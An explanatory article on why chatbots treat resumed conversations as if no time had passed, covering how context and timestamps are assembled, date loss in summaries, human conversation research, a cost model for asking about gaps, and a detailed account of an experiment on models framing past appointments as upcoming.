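# When a chatbot resumes an old conversation as if no time had passed

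## What the model is told about time when a chat is reopened

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude save each conversation, called a thread, so the user can continue it later. The gap is the real time between the last message before the user leaves and the first one after they return. A resumed thread is one that the user continues after a gap of days or more. In a resumed thread, the language model behind the chatbot can answer as if no time had passed. For example, it may help someone prepare for an appointment that is over, or warn them about an injury that has healed.

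*Why Time Matters For AI*, a web essay, describes a chatbot that misdated messages in a reopened chat. On 7 January 2026, a user sent the chatbot three messages, at 19:54, 19:56 and 19:59. The user returned to the chat on 16 January and asked for the approximate date and time of every message. The chatbot gave the right date and time for the first message but put the second and third at 17:00 and 17:05 on 16 January. It kept all the messages in order but placed the nine-day gap between the first two, which were sent two minutes apart. One thread with one unnamed model cannot show how common this mistake is. The essay does offer a plausible explanation, which is that chatbots commonly give the model the current date and the time of the first message but leave later messages undated.

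### What happens between two messages

The model keeps no record of the conversation. The operator (the company that runs the chatbot) stores the thread as text on its servers. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a single document called the context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions and facts from the operator. All the earlier messages follow in order, each labeled as the user's or the model's, and the new message goes at the end. The model reads the context, writes a reply and stops. The software adds the reply to the stored thread and assembles the whole context again when the next message arrives.

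Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. Each message in the guide's samples has two fields, a role and the content, and neither contains a timestamp. Developers may also include earlier "replies" that Claude never gave, and the model has no separate memory of the exchange to check them against.

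OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, so that a developer can return to it across sessions and send only the new input. This changes little for the model. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a developer who links a request to the previous response still pays for all the earlier text in the chain as input.

The model computes nothing during the gap. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standby state, as distinct from the active state, which lasts from reading the input to finishing the reply. The software around the model does keep track of time. To save money, operators keep a processed copy of a thread's text for a while, a technique called prompt caching. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, this copy expires after five minutes or an hour without use. The first reply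 after a longer break can be noticeably slower because the system has to process the whole thread again, but the model receives the same text either way.

What the context preserves is order. Earlier messages stand above later ones, so the model can tell that a user mentioned an injury before asking about exercise. Duration is harder. Wang and colleagues write the relation as

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

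where $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time on the clock, $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and $V$ is the number of seconds each token takes. For the model's own output $V$ is nearly constant, so longer replies take longer, and models can work with that. Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, told them that one model had produced both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. With no other clue, accuracy ran from 66.8% to 91.5%.

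A user can add text at any rate $V$, pasting five pages in a second or spending ten minutes on one line. During a gap the rate is zero, so three weeks can pass with no tokens added. If a model does estimate elapsed time from the amount of text, a resumed thread will look like one short sitting.

Das (2026) writes in *TIME* that unless the text states the time, a model will usually respond the same way whether the user was away for seconds or weeks. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure to account for the time between messages "temporal blindness".

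### One twisted knee, four arrangements

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday 2 March 2026 about a twisted knee, a painkiller and a doctor's appointment on Thursday. The model recommends rest and suggests some questions for the doctor. On Monday 23 March the user reopens the thread and types "Is it OK to keep going?" The text the model then receives depends on where, if anywhere, the operator has put a date, which varies between products. The table shows this text under four arrangements, leaving out the model's reply of 2 March, which comes between the user's two messages.

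| Arrangement | System prompt, as sent on 23 March | The knee message | The new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | You are a helpful assistant. | Twisted my knee this morning. Taking ibuprofen, seeing the doctor Thursday. | Is it OK to keep going? |
| Start date only | You are a helpful assistant. The current date is Monday 2 March 2026. | Twisted my knee this morning. Taking ibuprofen, seeing the doctor Thursday. | Is it OK to keep going? |
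| Today's date only | You are a helpful assistant. The current date is Monday 23 March 2026. | Twisted my knee this morning. Taking ibuprofen, seeing the doctor Thursday. | Is it OK to keep going? |
| Timestamp on every message | You are a helpful assistant. | [Mon 2026-03-02 18:10] Twisted my knee this morning. Taking ibuprofen, seeing the doctor Thursday. | [Mon 2026-03-23 09:25] Is it OK to keep going? |

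Without any dates, the context on 23 March is identical to what it would have been if the user had asked the question thirty seconds after reading the reply on 2 March. Identical text gives identical probabilities for every possible reply, so even a very capable model can't adjust its answer to the length of the gap. The text implies that the injury came before the question and that the visit was still ahead when the user mentioned it, but it doesn't show whether Thursday has passed.

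The meaning of the question also depends on how much time has passed. Half a minute later, "keep going" probably refers to taking the ibuprofen or walking on the knee. Three weeks later, it may refer to exercises that the doctor prescribed, or to three weeks of daily ibuprofen, which is a different medical matter from one day of it. A detail such as "the swelling has gone" would have given the model a clue that time had passed, but the user didn't include one.

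A start date can do more harm than no date. The sentence about the current date was true on 2 March, but the software sends it again on 23 March, when it is false and nothing else in the context contradicts it. Even a model that does its date arithmetic perfectly will take Thursday to mean 5 March, three days away, and advise the user to wait and see what the doctor thinks. The wording "This conversation began on 2 March" would avoid this error because it stays true whenever the user returns and doesn't claim to give the current date.

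Operators can save money by leaving an old date in the system prompt unchanged. Prompt caching works only if the new request matches the stored copy exactly from its first character. The system prompt sits near the top, so changing a date there forces the system to process everything after it again. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) lists a detailed timestamp in the system prompt among the things that have broken its caching, and advises developers to put the updated time in the next message instead. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes another option, appending a second system message near the end of the context, for example as a "freshness note", which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

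Cost is a weak reason to keep the old date at the top of a thread after a gap of weeks. The cached copy expired within an hour or so of the user's leaving, so the system has to reprocess the old messages whether or not the date changes.

Supplying only today's date has the opposite defect, because the old messages remain undated. The same goes for a clock tool, a function that the model can call to get the current date and time. The easiest reading of the knee message is then that the user wrote it today, so "this morning" becomes the morning of 23 March and Thursday becomes 26 March. The reply shows upcoming framing, which means that it treats an event as still ahead, in this case wrongly. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of misreading, in which "tonight" and "tomorrow" in old notes are interpreted relative to the day of return, as one explanation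 for the mistakes it reports in resumed threads.

*Why Time Matters For AI* leads with an example that is easier than the knee one in one respect. A user books a health check for 6 May, comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The thread contains a calendar date, so today's date is enough to show that the check-up is past. Today's date is not enough for the knee thread, which says only "Thursday", or for another case from the paper, in which a chatbot advises against exercise because the user mentioned a kink in the neck two weeks earlier. If the operator also supplied the time of the first message, as in the January thread, that would be enough for a thread as short as the knee one, since "Thursday" could again be read as 5 March. In a longer thread, the date of the first message and today's date would not show where the break fell.

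A timestamp, a record of the date and time at which someone sent a message, supplies most of this missing information when every message has one. With timestamps of 2 March and 23 March, the model can calculate that 21 days have passed and that Thursday was 5 March, 18 days ago. In their tests, Cheng and colleagues put a timestamp at the start of every message, including the model's replies. In a variant, they calculated the elapsed time themselves and stated it in the text. Das puts a similar tag on the user's messages and adds entries that contain only a time, to mark periods of silence. Timestamps make a correct answer possible, but a model may still fail to use them.

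Even then, the timestamps do not show whether the user saw the doctor, what the doctor advised, or whether the user is still taking ibuprofen. The visit is passed-unresolved, meaning that its date has gone by and the thread does not record the outcome.

### When a summary replaces the old messages

A model can take in only so much text at once, so operators shorten very long threads. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, when a thread nears the limit on a paid plan with code execution switched on, Claude summarises the earlier messages, while the full history stays in storage. Most of the Claude models on Anthropic's list take 500,000 or a million tokens, and 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. A chat about one knee will never reach the limit, but a thread used as a health diary for a year might.

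The summary then replaces the messages in the context, and any timestamps on those messages are lost unless the summary repeats them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says developers can write their own summary instructions in case the default summary drops something a later turn needs. OpenAI's equivalent produces an item that people cannot read, as OpenAI's *Compaction* states, so an outsider cannot check whether a date survived.

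In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) measured what happens to dates when a model summarises a conversation, using ten long dialogues from LoCoMo, a standard test of conversational memory. The instructions told the model to keep facts, causes, decisions and open plans, but did not mention time. One speaker described going to a support group "last night — 7 May" and speaking for about ten minutes. The model's summary of this was that she had attended a support group and found it meaningful. Of 952 time expressions, 3.05% survived word for word. This rose to 62.39% after Kyrkewood added one sentence requiring the model to preserve dates, times and durations.

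The 3.05% overstates the problem, because a summary rewords nearly everything, and only 8.03% of names survived word for word. A model's accuracy in answering questions from the summaries is better evidence. With the added sentence, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 47.0% on questions about when something happened, and changed much less on other kinds of question.

An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, reports a steeper fall on the same dialogues. A model answered 62.3% of the "when" questions correctly when given the full text, but only 0.9% when given rolling summaries and the last five turns. Those summaries lost almost all the information, not only the dates, and accuracy across all the question types in the comparison fell from 59.9% to 5.7%. An's result therefore shows the risk of crude summaries in general, so Kyrkewood's is the relevant result for dates.

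Keeping the user's words is not always enough, either. Kyrkewood's added sentence gives "last Tuesday" as an example of what to preserve, but without the date of the message, "last Tuesday" is as ambiguous as "Thursday" in the knee thread. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes a system that converts such phrases into calendar dates when it stores a fact, while the date of the session is still available. Its comparison system retrieved the original passage later and left the model to work out the date, sometimes from text that lacked the date it needed to count from. The converting system's advantage came mainly from questions about time. The same precaution would suit a memory feature, which carries notes about the user from one thread to another. A note that says "doctor's visit on 5 March 2026" instead of "doctor's visit Thursday" is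 still usable in April.

### Why this is neither forgetting nor old training data

Unless the earlier messages in a resumed thread have been summarised, they are all still in the context, so the model has not forgotten them. It reads the details about the knee, the ibuprofen and the visit correctly. In Su and colleagues' health-check example, the booking record will always correctly answer "When was my appointment?", but it has been no use as a guide to this evening since 6 May. Such a record is stale information, meaning that it was true or useful when the user gave it and may no longer be. Putting the old text back in front of the model would fix forgetting, but it doesn't help here because the old text causes the error.

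Outdated training data are another separate problem. A model learns from text collected up to some date, so it may lack information about later events, such as an election result or a new drug. Das observes that most earlier research on time and language models concerns time in this sense, as part of the facts about the world. A newer model or a web search can supply the missing news, but not the date a particular user twisted a knee. Even a model that finished training this morning would receive the same undated message. If the context contained both dates, a model several years old could subtract 2 March from 23 March. The two problems overlap when the context contains no date at all, because the model can then guess even the current year only from the text it was trained on.

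## What a good reply after a gap has to do

Working out that 21 days have passed doesn't settle how a model should reply. The reply can include a question about the gap, allow for it in a few words, or carry on as before. People face the same choice whenever they get back in touch. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in detail, have described how people handle it.

### How people pick up a conversation

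Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening Up Closings* (1973), found that a speaker usually offers to end a phone call, with an "OK" or an "I gotta go", before saying goodbye. This gives the other person a chance to raise anything still unmentioned. Callers often use these last moments to repeat an arrangement, such as "See you Wednesday". A chatbot user can just stop typing, so the end of a thread often doesn't show whether the user had finished or meant to come back.

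Schegloff and Sacks exclude from this account talk between people who share a house, an office or a car, and who are therefore in a "continuing state of incipient talk". These people can fall silent and start again without a greeting, and they treat the silence as an adjournment. Schegloff's later chapter, *Beginnings in the telephone*, adds that such a silence can last a very long time by the standards of conversation.

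A saved thread is much like a shared office, because the old messages are still on the screen and the user can add another without saying hello. But people who share an office also see each other between conversations. The chatbot has missed the limp or the afternoon off for the doctor that a colleague would have noticed.

*The pragmatics of intimacy* (Marquez-Reiter and Frohlich, 2020) examines 51 messages and calls between two friends over 16 days. Of their 26 text messages, 18 had no greeting. One text, sent after at least 36 hours without contact, opened with a verdict on a television programme, which made sense because both women were watching it. Several of the greetings came in the first message of the day or after a weekend apart. Marquez-Reiter and Frohlich argue that such short openings work only if each friend knows what has been going on in the other's life. A chatbot plainly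 doesn't know this about its user, though one pair who shared a lift to work can't show how everyone behaves.

People with less contact ask. Marquez-Reiter and Frohlich cite a study by Drew and Chilton of weekly phone calls between a mother and her adult daughter, who regularly began by asking about things that had come up in their last call. Button and Casey (1985), in *Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit*, call such questions "itemised news enquiries" and describe three forms:

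- a request for the latest on something under way ("When are you getting your dining room suite?")
- a question about a known trouble ("How's your foot?")
- a question about a setting that tends to produce news ("How's everything at the restaurant?")

A question about something specific, such as "How's your foot?", shows that the speaker knows something about the matter and treats the other person as knowing more. That question got the answer "Oh it's healing beautifully", which left room to say more. "How are you?" shows no such knowledge and may get only a word in return.

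The wording of these questions also matters for a chatbot, because some assume more than others. "How's your foot?" works whatever condition the foot is in, while "When are you getting your dining room suite?" assumes that the furniture hasn't arrived. That was correct in the recorded call, but if the furniture had come a month earlier, the same question would have been a case of upcoming framing.

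Sigman (1991), as summarised by Gilbertson and colleagues (1998) in *Relational continuity constructional units and the maintenance of relationships*, proposed that a relationship continues through absences because people do things before, during and after each one to bridge it. Gilbertson and colleagues surveyed both partners in 56 couples. When women did more of this before and after absences, both they and their partners tended to be more satisfied. After accounting for how much time the couples spent together, the researchers report links only between satisfaction and what people did before parting. This is rather weak evidence for catching up afterwards, and a couple's satisfaction is a poor measure of a chatbot's usefulness.

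The idea of preparing for an absence still applies. On 2 March, a model that has the current date can write "your visit on Thursday 5 March" instead of just "Thursday".

### Before and after the date

Su and colleagues define what a reply should assume about a planned event. Let $m$ be the record of the event, $d(m)$ its date and $t^*$ the present moment. Suppose that the user asks for advice about what to do next and that the thread does not record how the event turned out. The state that the reply should adopt is then

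$$\sigma_{\text{req}}(t^*, m) = \begin{cases} \text{upcoming} & \text{if } t^* < d(m) \\ \text{passed-unresolved} & \text{if } t^* > d(m) \end{cases}$$

The record and the question are the same on both lines, and only the time differs. If the user asks for advice as of some other date, $t^*$ is that date. The formula doesn't cover the day of the event, when the right answer depends on the hour, or questions about the record itself, such as when the appointment was.

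In the knee thread, the doctor's visit is passed-unresolved from 6 March until the user says what happened, however long that takes.

A reply can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can treat the doctor's appointment as still ahead and suggest questions to ask, or it can assume the appointment took place and, for example, tell the user to keep following the doctor's advice. If the appointment fell through, that advice depends on an examination that never happened. Even "How did the appointment go?" assumes the user went, while "Did you get to see the doctor?" does not. Correcting the first error can cause the second. When Su and colleagues explicitly told models that the date had passed, the replies often used wording that suggested the event had taken place.

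A reply that avoids both errors must also help with what the user asked. The users in Su and colleagues' test asked how to plan their evening, and an acceptable reply had to offer something suitable for that evening. Six replies dropped the expired appointment but still failed because they only asked which event the user meant. The distinction is not entirely clear, since the scoring rules list clarifying the event as one kind of suitable guidance, and one accepted reply ended by asking which upcoming event to plan for. The requirement still seems right, because someone who asks about tonight should get an answer they can use in time.

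### Why an expired plan is hard to drop

People also act on plans that have expired. Psychologists study this as part of prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, at the right time. Most failures are omissions, such as forgetting to make a phone call. In a commission error, someone instead repeats an action they have already completed, such as taking the evening's medication twice.

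Scullin and Bugg, in *Failing to forget*, asked people to perform an action whenever a certain cue appeared, later told them the task was finished, and then showed them the cue again. About a quarter still performed the action. Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, reviewed 36 such studies and concluded that a finished intention weakens gradually rather than switching off "like a light switch", and that it sometimes returns when the old cue reappears.

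An intention that was never carried out is harder to drop. In Bugg and Scullin's experiments (*Controlling Intentions*, 2013), participants learned to press Q when they saw the words "corn" or "dancer". Some then saw four of these target words and others saw none, and afterward everyone was told that the task was over. When the words turned up in a later task, the people who had already pressed the key found it easier to stop. One possible explanation, described by Möschl and colleagues, is that performing an action leaves a memory to which the mind can attach a "stop-tag", and people who never performed the action have no such memory.

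Su and colleagues compare their models' mistakes to these commission errors. The case in which people never got to act seems the closest match, because a passed-unresolved event leaves a plan in the thread with no sign that it is finished. According to Möschl and colleagues, errors are more likely when the old cue is conspicuous, strongly tied to the action, and met in the same task as before. A resumed thread creates similar circumstances by putting the same preparation notes in front of the model in the same conversation.

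This is only a comparison, and the human evidence is limited. Most studies tested 9 to 40 people per condition or study, and the ones that looked for fading over time covered about 3 to 10 minutes, so they can't show what happens over weeks. Within those minutes, finished intentions weakened as people met the old cue again and responded to it in a new way, not simply because time passed. If anything similar applies to models, a longer gap won't help much by itself, and the thread needs an explicit statement that the date has passed. Su and colleagues got their lowest rate of upcoming framing when they supplied one.

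### When asking is worth the trouble

The two-state definition works for events with dates, but much of what a user tells a chatbot, such as a sore knee or a daily dose of ibuprofen, has no set end date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's circumstances as not directly observable by the model. Each message reveals part of them, and they may change without the user saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and later asks for help planning the commute. The model can at least reason from the broken leg in that case. In the knee thread, the length of the gap is the only hint that anything has changed, so the model has to judge how likely it is that the old information is still true.

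A small calculation shows what that judgment involves. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a fact has a half-life of 14 days, meaning that after each 14 days the chance that it still holds has halved. Asking the user about it costs 1 unit of annoyance, and acting on it when it is stale costs 5. If the fact has half-life $h$ and a mistake costs $L$, the expected cost of continuing without a question after a gap of $t$ days is

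$$C_{\text{continue}}(t) = L\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

After one day the chance that the fact is stale is about 4.8%, so continuing costs about 0.24, well below the price of a question. After 21 days the chance is about 65% and the cost about 3.2. If a question costs $c$, the two options break even at

$$t_{\text{ask}} = h \log_2 \frac{L}{L - c}$$

which here comes to about 4.5 days. If a mistake costs no more than a question, asking is never worthwhile.

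The result depends heavily on the thread's topic. The numbers in the table below are again made up, and asking a question always carries a penalty of 1.

| What the thread contains | Half-life | Cost of acting on it when stale | Ask after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 14 days | 5 | 4.5 days |
| A soup recipe | 5 years | 2 | 5 years |
| A half-written story | any | 0.5 | never |
| A drug dose | 30 days | 100 | about 10 hours |
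| An air fare for a trip | 3 days | 5 | about 1 day |

Whether a chatbot should check that a user's drug dose is still current depends far more on the harm a mistake could do than on how often doses change. Even if doses had a half-life of six months, meaning that half of them changed in that time, checking would become worthwhile in less than three days. A recipe stays usable for years, but a remark in the same thread about chicken thawing in the fridge goes out of date much sooner, so it would be a mistake to use a single half-life for the whole thread.

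The travel plan needs two kinds of reasoning. The fare goes out of date gradually, and the model can look it up again instead of asking the user. The flight has a fixed date, so no half-life describes it well. The two-state definition fits it because, unless the airline changes the schedule, the flight is still upcoming on the morning of departure and is over by the next day.

The calculation also assumes that the user's new question depends on the old fact, which often isn't true. If someone reopens the knee thread to ask how to spell "ibuprofen", the chatbot should just give the spelling. If there is only an even chance that the old fact matters, the expected harm from a mistake halves and the break-even point moves from 4.5 days to just over 10.

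### The case for continuing without comment

Many people reopen a thread because they want it to continue unchanged. A user with a half-written story, for example, wants the next scene in the same voice. The thread already contains everything needed to write it, so asking about the past three weeks would interrupt the user.

Research on silences in conversation gives this some support. Hoey (2015), in *Lapses*, shows that people can treat a silence as the end of the talk, as allowable, or as conspicuous. *How speakers continue with talk after a lapse in conversation* (2018) compares ending the encounter, returning to an earlier matter, and starting a new one. It finds suggestive evidence that people prefer to return to the earlier one. But the people in these studies were still together during the silences, so the findings are weak evidence about a gap of three weeks.

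Following the calculation could make routine questions tiresome. Suppose a user returns every week to a thread containing the 14-day fact. After seven days, the penalty is about 1.5 for continuing and 1 for asking, so the model should ask every time. But the fact will still hold on about 71% of those visits, so the user would usually have to answer that nothing had changed. By the fifth or sixth week, the penalty for asking would probably be higher than 1. If it rises to 2, the break-even point moves past ten days and the model should no longer ask every week.

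A common answer to this objection is that, instead of asking a question, the model can include a brief assumption in its reply, such as "If your appointment on 5 March has already happened, go by what the doctor told you." Reading one clause takes the user less effort than answering a question, but it also gives less protection, because the user may skim past the clause or be in a situation it doesn't cover.

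Suppose the clause carries a penalty of 0.2 and leaves 30% of the harm from a stale fact. With the original numbers, the three options compare as follows.

| Gap | Continue | State an assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 7 days | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 21 days | 3.23 | 1.17 | 1 |

Continuing the conversation is best for gaps of up to a little over a day, stating an assumption is best from then until about day 15, and asking a question is slightly better after that. Stating the assumption therefore works for gaps of moderate length when the stakes are ordinary. It does much worse for the drug dose, because 30% of a very large harm is still large, and asking becomes the better choice after little more than a day.

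An assumption beginning with "if" also works when the model doesn't know how long the gap was. Without dates in the context, the model can't calculate a break-even point, but "if you've already seen the doctor" is correct at any time. The drawback is that the model would have to say it every time, even to a user who mentioned Thursday's appointment thirty seconds ago.

A reply may also depend on several assumptions at once. In the knee thread, the doctor's visit, the ibuprofen and the state of the knee are all uncertain, which makes at least eight combinations, too many for a readable reply to cover. The model has to address the one or two uncertainties that would most change its advice. On 23 March it might write: "If you saw the doctor on 5 March, follow what they said about exercise. If you didn't, stop anything that makes the knee hurt. Are you still taking the ibuprofen every day?" The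 user can act on the first two sentences immediately, and the question is about the drug, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

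## The experiment that changed only the date of return

Su and colleagues tested whether models change their advice once a planned event is over. They wrote chats about upcoming events, then varied the date the user returned while keeping the chat and the user's new question the same. If a model gives the same advice the day before an appointment and a month afterward, it has not used the date.

The chats are synthetic service conversations in Chinese that begin on 1 March 2026 and cover 14 main types of event. Each contains four records: a booking confirmation, notes on how to prepare, an unrelated invitation, and the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. When the user returns, they ask the model to use the information it already has to suggest how to arrange the evening, without mentioning an event or a date.

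A virtual clock set the day of return. In the main comparison, the user came back one day before the event, 30 days after it or 120 days after it. The paper calls the later returns hiatuses of 30 and 120 days, but it counts those days from the event, so the user had been away for longer. For example, someone who wrote on 1 March about a check-up on 6 May and returned on 5 June, 30 days after the check-up, had been away for 96 days.

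### A check-up on 6 May, a return on 5 June

That check-up is a 9 a.m. medical examination for a new job. When the user returns on 5 June and asks about the evening, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash calls the clock tool and gets the correct date. In the reasoning it writes before its final answer, it places the check-up one month in the past.

The final answer then prepares the user for the check-up. It advises them to write the key details on paper, including 6 May at 9 AM and the confirmation form, and to verify their name, ID number and clinic location. It also tells them to sleep early and try again tomorrow. This repeats the March plan almost word for word, and it is incoherent because by 5 June an appointment on 6 May has already passed.

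DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the successor model, received the same thread and the same clock reading. It wrote in its trace that the check-up was long past, dropped the preparation, and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to plan for.

### Five ways of supplying the date

Su and colleagues tested five models under five conditions and collected 940 replies. Every condition gave the models the thread and the question, but what else the models had differed between conditions.

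| Arrangement | What the model also received | Name in the paper | Day of return | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing, but it could call a clock tool | Natural | 1 day before the event, 30 and 120 days after | 210 |
| Date in the prompt | The current date and time, placed before the question | Delivered | 1 day before, 30 and 120 days after | 210 |
| Clock result inserted | A finished clock call and the time it returned | Forced | 30 and 120 days after | 190 |
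| Comparison stated | A note with today's date, the event's date, and whether the event's date has passed | Relation | 30 and 120 days after | 190 |
| Date in the request | A request for advice as of a named date, with the clock set to match | User-reference | 15 days before, 30 days after | 140 |

Given only the question, a model must recognize that it needs the date, look it up, compare it with the date of the event, and change its advice. Putting the date in the prompt or inserting a clock result removes the need to look it up. Stating the comparison leaves only the change of advice. Putting the date in the request is a slightly different test, because it measures whether a model will adopt a point in time when the user asks it to.

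The main measure is upcoming framing, which here covers preparation, reminders and reassurance about the event. Another language model, GLM-5.3-flash, labeled each reply for upcoming framing, for whether it placed the event in the past, and for whether its advice was acceptable. It was not shown which arrangement had produced the reply, and it had to support every label with a quotation. Word-matching rules searched the reasoning traces and final answers for statements that the date had passed, and also searched the final answers for words associated with completion.

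A second judge from OpenAI's GPT family independently scored 408 of the replies. The two judges agreed on upcoming framing in 366 of the 379 cases where both gave a clear label, and on the acceptability of the advice in 370 of 391. Two language models could make the same mistakes, but the word-matching rule is a cruder check that depends on neither. The rule was consistent with the first judge's label in 605 of 633 replies after the event, meaning that the reply either treated the event as upcoming or stated that its date had passed, but not both. Some replies received no clear label, so the denominators below vary.

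### Errors after a correct clock reading

Weak arithmetic was not the problem for most of the models. In a separate test with both dates given, four of the five answered 69 or 70 of 70 calendar questions correctly. Alibaba's qwen3-vl-plus got 57 right, including only 1 of the 14 questions that asked it to classify a date as past.

On the day before the event, all 65 clearly labelled replies to the bare question correctly treated the event as upcoming. After the event, 73 of 124 still did. The error rate after the event is 52% if the unlabelled replies are counted as correct and 64% if they are counted as errors.

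After the event's date, replies still described the event as upcoming in 42 of 92 cases when the model had called the clock, and in 31 of 32 when it had not. This gap is weak evidence that calling the clock helps, because the comparison is largely between different models. Of the 32 replies without a clock call, 26 came from qwen3-vl-plus, which never called the clock after the event had passed. The 31 errors are also unsurprising, since those models had no current date to go by.

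The 42 errors need more explanation because the model had the current date in those cases. Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning traces, which four of the five models expose. They pooled 346 replies from the three arrangements in which the model had the current date but had to compare it with the event's date itself. In 342 of these replies, the model wrote in its trace that the event's date had passed. The final answer still described the event as upcoming in 120 replies, and 116 of those were among the 342. Failure to notice that the date had passed can therefore account for only a few of the errors.

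The user usually gets no sign of this. Across the four arrangements that used the current date, 153 replies written after the event treated it as upcoming, and the word-matching rule found a statement that the date had passed in only 16 of them. In those 16, the user could notice the contradiction. The others contain a plausible plan for the evening, with no sign that the model had just written the opposite.

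Saying that the models "noticed" the date had passed goes a little beyond the evidence. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) warns that a visible trace is not a faithful record of what a model computed, and that some providers show only a paraphrase. In that paper's task, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning in 434 of 697 incorrect traces. In the 116 cases here, the models wrote that the date had passed and then answered as if it hadn't, but the traces don't establish what happened inside the models in between.

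### Which information changed the answer

The table shows how many replies still framed the event as upcoming after it had passed, out of those with a clear label. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is another Alibaba model, and hy3 is a model that Tencent (2026) officially released on 6 July.

| Model | Question only | Date in the prompt | Clock result inserted | Comparison stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
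| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| All | 73 of 124 | 32 of 132 | 48 of 188 | 0 of 189 |

Some arrangements included more episodes than others, so it is fairest to compare pairs of replies by the same model, on the same episode, at the same date. Putting the date in the prompt cut errors from 71 to 28 across 118 such pairs. It corrected the framing in 48 pairs and made it worse in 5. Inserting the clock result cut errors from 73 to 32 across 124 pairs, and stating the comparison cut them from 73 to 0 across 123.

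More than half of the improvement from the date alone came from qwen3-vl-plus. It went from 25 errors to 1 in 26 pairs when the date was in the prompt, and from 25 to 0 when the clock result was inserted. The other models also improved, but much less, going from 46 errors to 27 in 92 pairs with the date in the prompt, and from 48 to 32 in 98 pairs with the clock result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed with an inserted clock result, going from 21 errors to 19 in 25 pairs, which makes sense because it was already calling the clock almost every time.

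The models failed for two different reasons. qwen3-vl-plus lacked the date, and supplying it was enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 had the date but didn't use it. Oddly, qwen3-vl-plus made the best use of the date despite being the worst at classifying past dates, while the other two made most of the remaining errors despite perfect scores on the calendar questions. A test of date arithmetic is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a resumed thread.

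The stated comparison worked for every model, with no errors in 189 replies. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, because as a rough statistical rule, zero events in $n$ independent trials are consistent with a rate of up to about $3/n$. Even that would be far below 59%. People seem to respond less completely, since in *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, some participants still carried out an intention after the researchers had cancelled it.

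The note also led to the opposite error, treating the check-up as done when it had only come due. Of the 189 replies, 102 used wording associated with completion. But the rule behind this count only matches words, so a cautious "if you've already had the check-up" could trigger it as easily as "now that you've had the check-up". The number of replies that assumed an outcome may be far below 102.

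Asking for advice as of a named date worked about as well as the note. With that request, all 70 replies treated the event as upcoming 15 days before it, and none of 69 did so 30 days after it. Simply stating the date in the prompt provides nearly the same information, but it still left 11 errors at 30 days in the 62 cases that Su and colleagues could match across the two later returns. The difference seems to be whether the date is part of what the user asks for or only accompanies the request. The comparison is only suggestive because the sets of replies differed somewhat between arrangements.

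### More time did not help

With an inserted clock result, the chatbot mistook a past appointment for an upcoming one more often when it was four months in the past than when it was one month in the past, though one might expect the opposite. Errors rose from 18 at day 30 to 30 at day 120 in 93 matched cases.

Only the cases that changed tell us anything about the effect of time. There were 14, of which 13 changed from correct to upcoming and 1 changed back. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be

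$$2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0} + \binom{14}{1}}{2^{14}} = \frac{30}{16384} \approx 0.002$$

After Su and colleagues corrected for having made three such comparisons, the figure was about 0.005, still small.

All of these errors, however, came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5. These two models account for 38 of the 93 cases, and their errors rose from 18 to 30, while the other three models showed no rise. With the date in the prompt, errors went from 11 to 19 of 62, but 6 cases moved the other way, and a split like that is not unusual by chance. With the question only, errors went from 34 to 35 of 55. The safest reading is that waiting longer doesn't make the problem go away. The evidence that it makes the problem worse comes from two models under one arrangement.

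### From DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its successor

When given only the question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used upcoming framing in 84% of the replies with a clear label, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used it in none. The newer model's result is based on 21 replies, because 7 of its 28 had no clear label. However the unlabeled replies are counted, the newer model's rate would be at most 25% and the older model's at least 75%, so the missing labels can't explain the difference.

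The cause of the improvement is much less clear. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, new pretraining methods and a larger round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Any or all of these might have helped. The older model also has more than one version. DeepSeek retrained V4-Flash in July without changing its structure or size, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), and Su and colleagues don't specify which version they ran.

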